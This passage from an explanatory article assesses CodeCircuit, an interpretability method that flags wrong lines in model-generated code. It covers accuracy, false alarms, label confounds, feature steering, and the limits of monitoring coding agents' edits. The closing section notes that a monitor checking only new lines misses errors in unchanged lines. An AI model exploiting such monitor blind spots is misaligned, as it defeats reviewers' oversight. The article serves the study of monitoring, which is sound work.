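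| Language | AUROC | Best other method | Correct lines flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 51.4 | 77.8% |
| Java | 68.1 | 57.5 | 79.7% |
| C++ | 72.2 | 59.1 | 80.5% |

An AUROC of 50 is chance. The graphs clearly did better than the other methods, which mostly used the model's confidence in its output. But a reviewer would still face many false alarms, as the last column shows. In the Python data, 18.4% of lines were wrong. At that rate, the classifier would catch about 175 of the 184 wrong lines in every 1,000, but it would also flag about 635 correct ones. Probes for variables' roles had a similar weakness on individual programs.

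The classifier also transferred poorly between languages. After training on Java, it scored only 55.4 on Python.

The labels are also a problem. GPT-4o judged the lines and had instructions to mark every line after the first mistake as wrong too. Later lines were therefore more likely to be labeled "wrong", and a graph could reveal a line's position in the program. He and colleagues did not compare their method with a classifier that used only the line number. GPT-4o also had instructions to ignore the names of variables and functions, so it may have missed some wrong references.

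In one example, suppressing a single feature made the model correct a binary search, changing `high = mid` to `high = mid - 1`. He et al. report that strengthening features associated with variable binding also fixed some errors, but they don't say how often this worked.

CodeCircuit is a long way from use on real repositories. It skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, and building the graphs takes much more computation than generating the code. It also needs access to the model's activations, which outside reviewers usually don't have for commercial agents.

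An agent's edit can also cause a wrong reference in a line the agent did not write. In `save`, the wrong reference is in the last line, which the edit left unchanged. A monitor that checks only new lines could catch this error only by flagging the loop, which writes the extra copies correctly.

A realistic test would use edits that compile and pass the project's existing tests, some with wrong references and some without. It would count the wrong references that a probe or graph classifier finds but a comparison of reaching definitions misses, and the correct edits that the probe or classifier flags by mistake. Neither study includes such a test.
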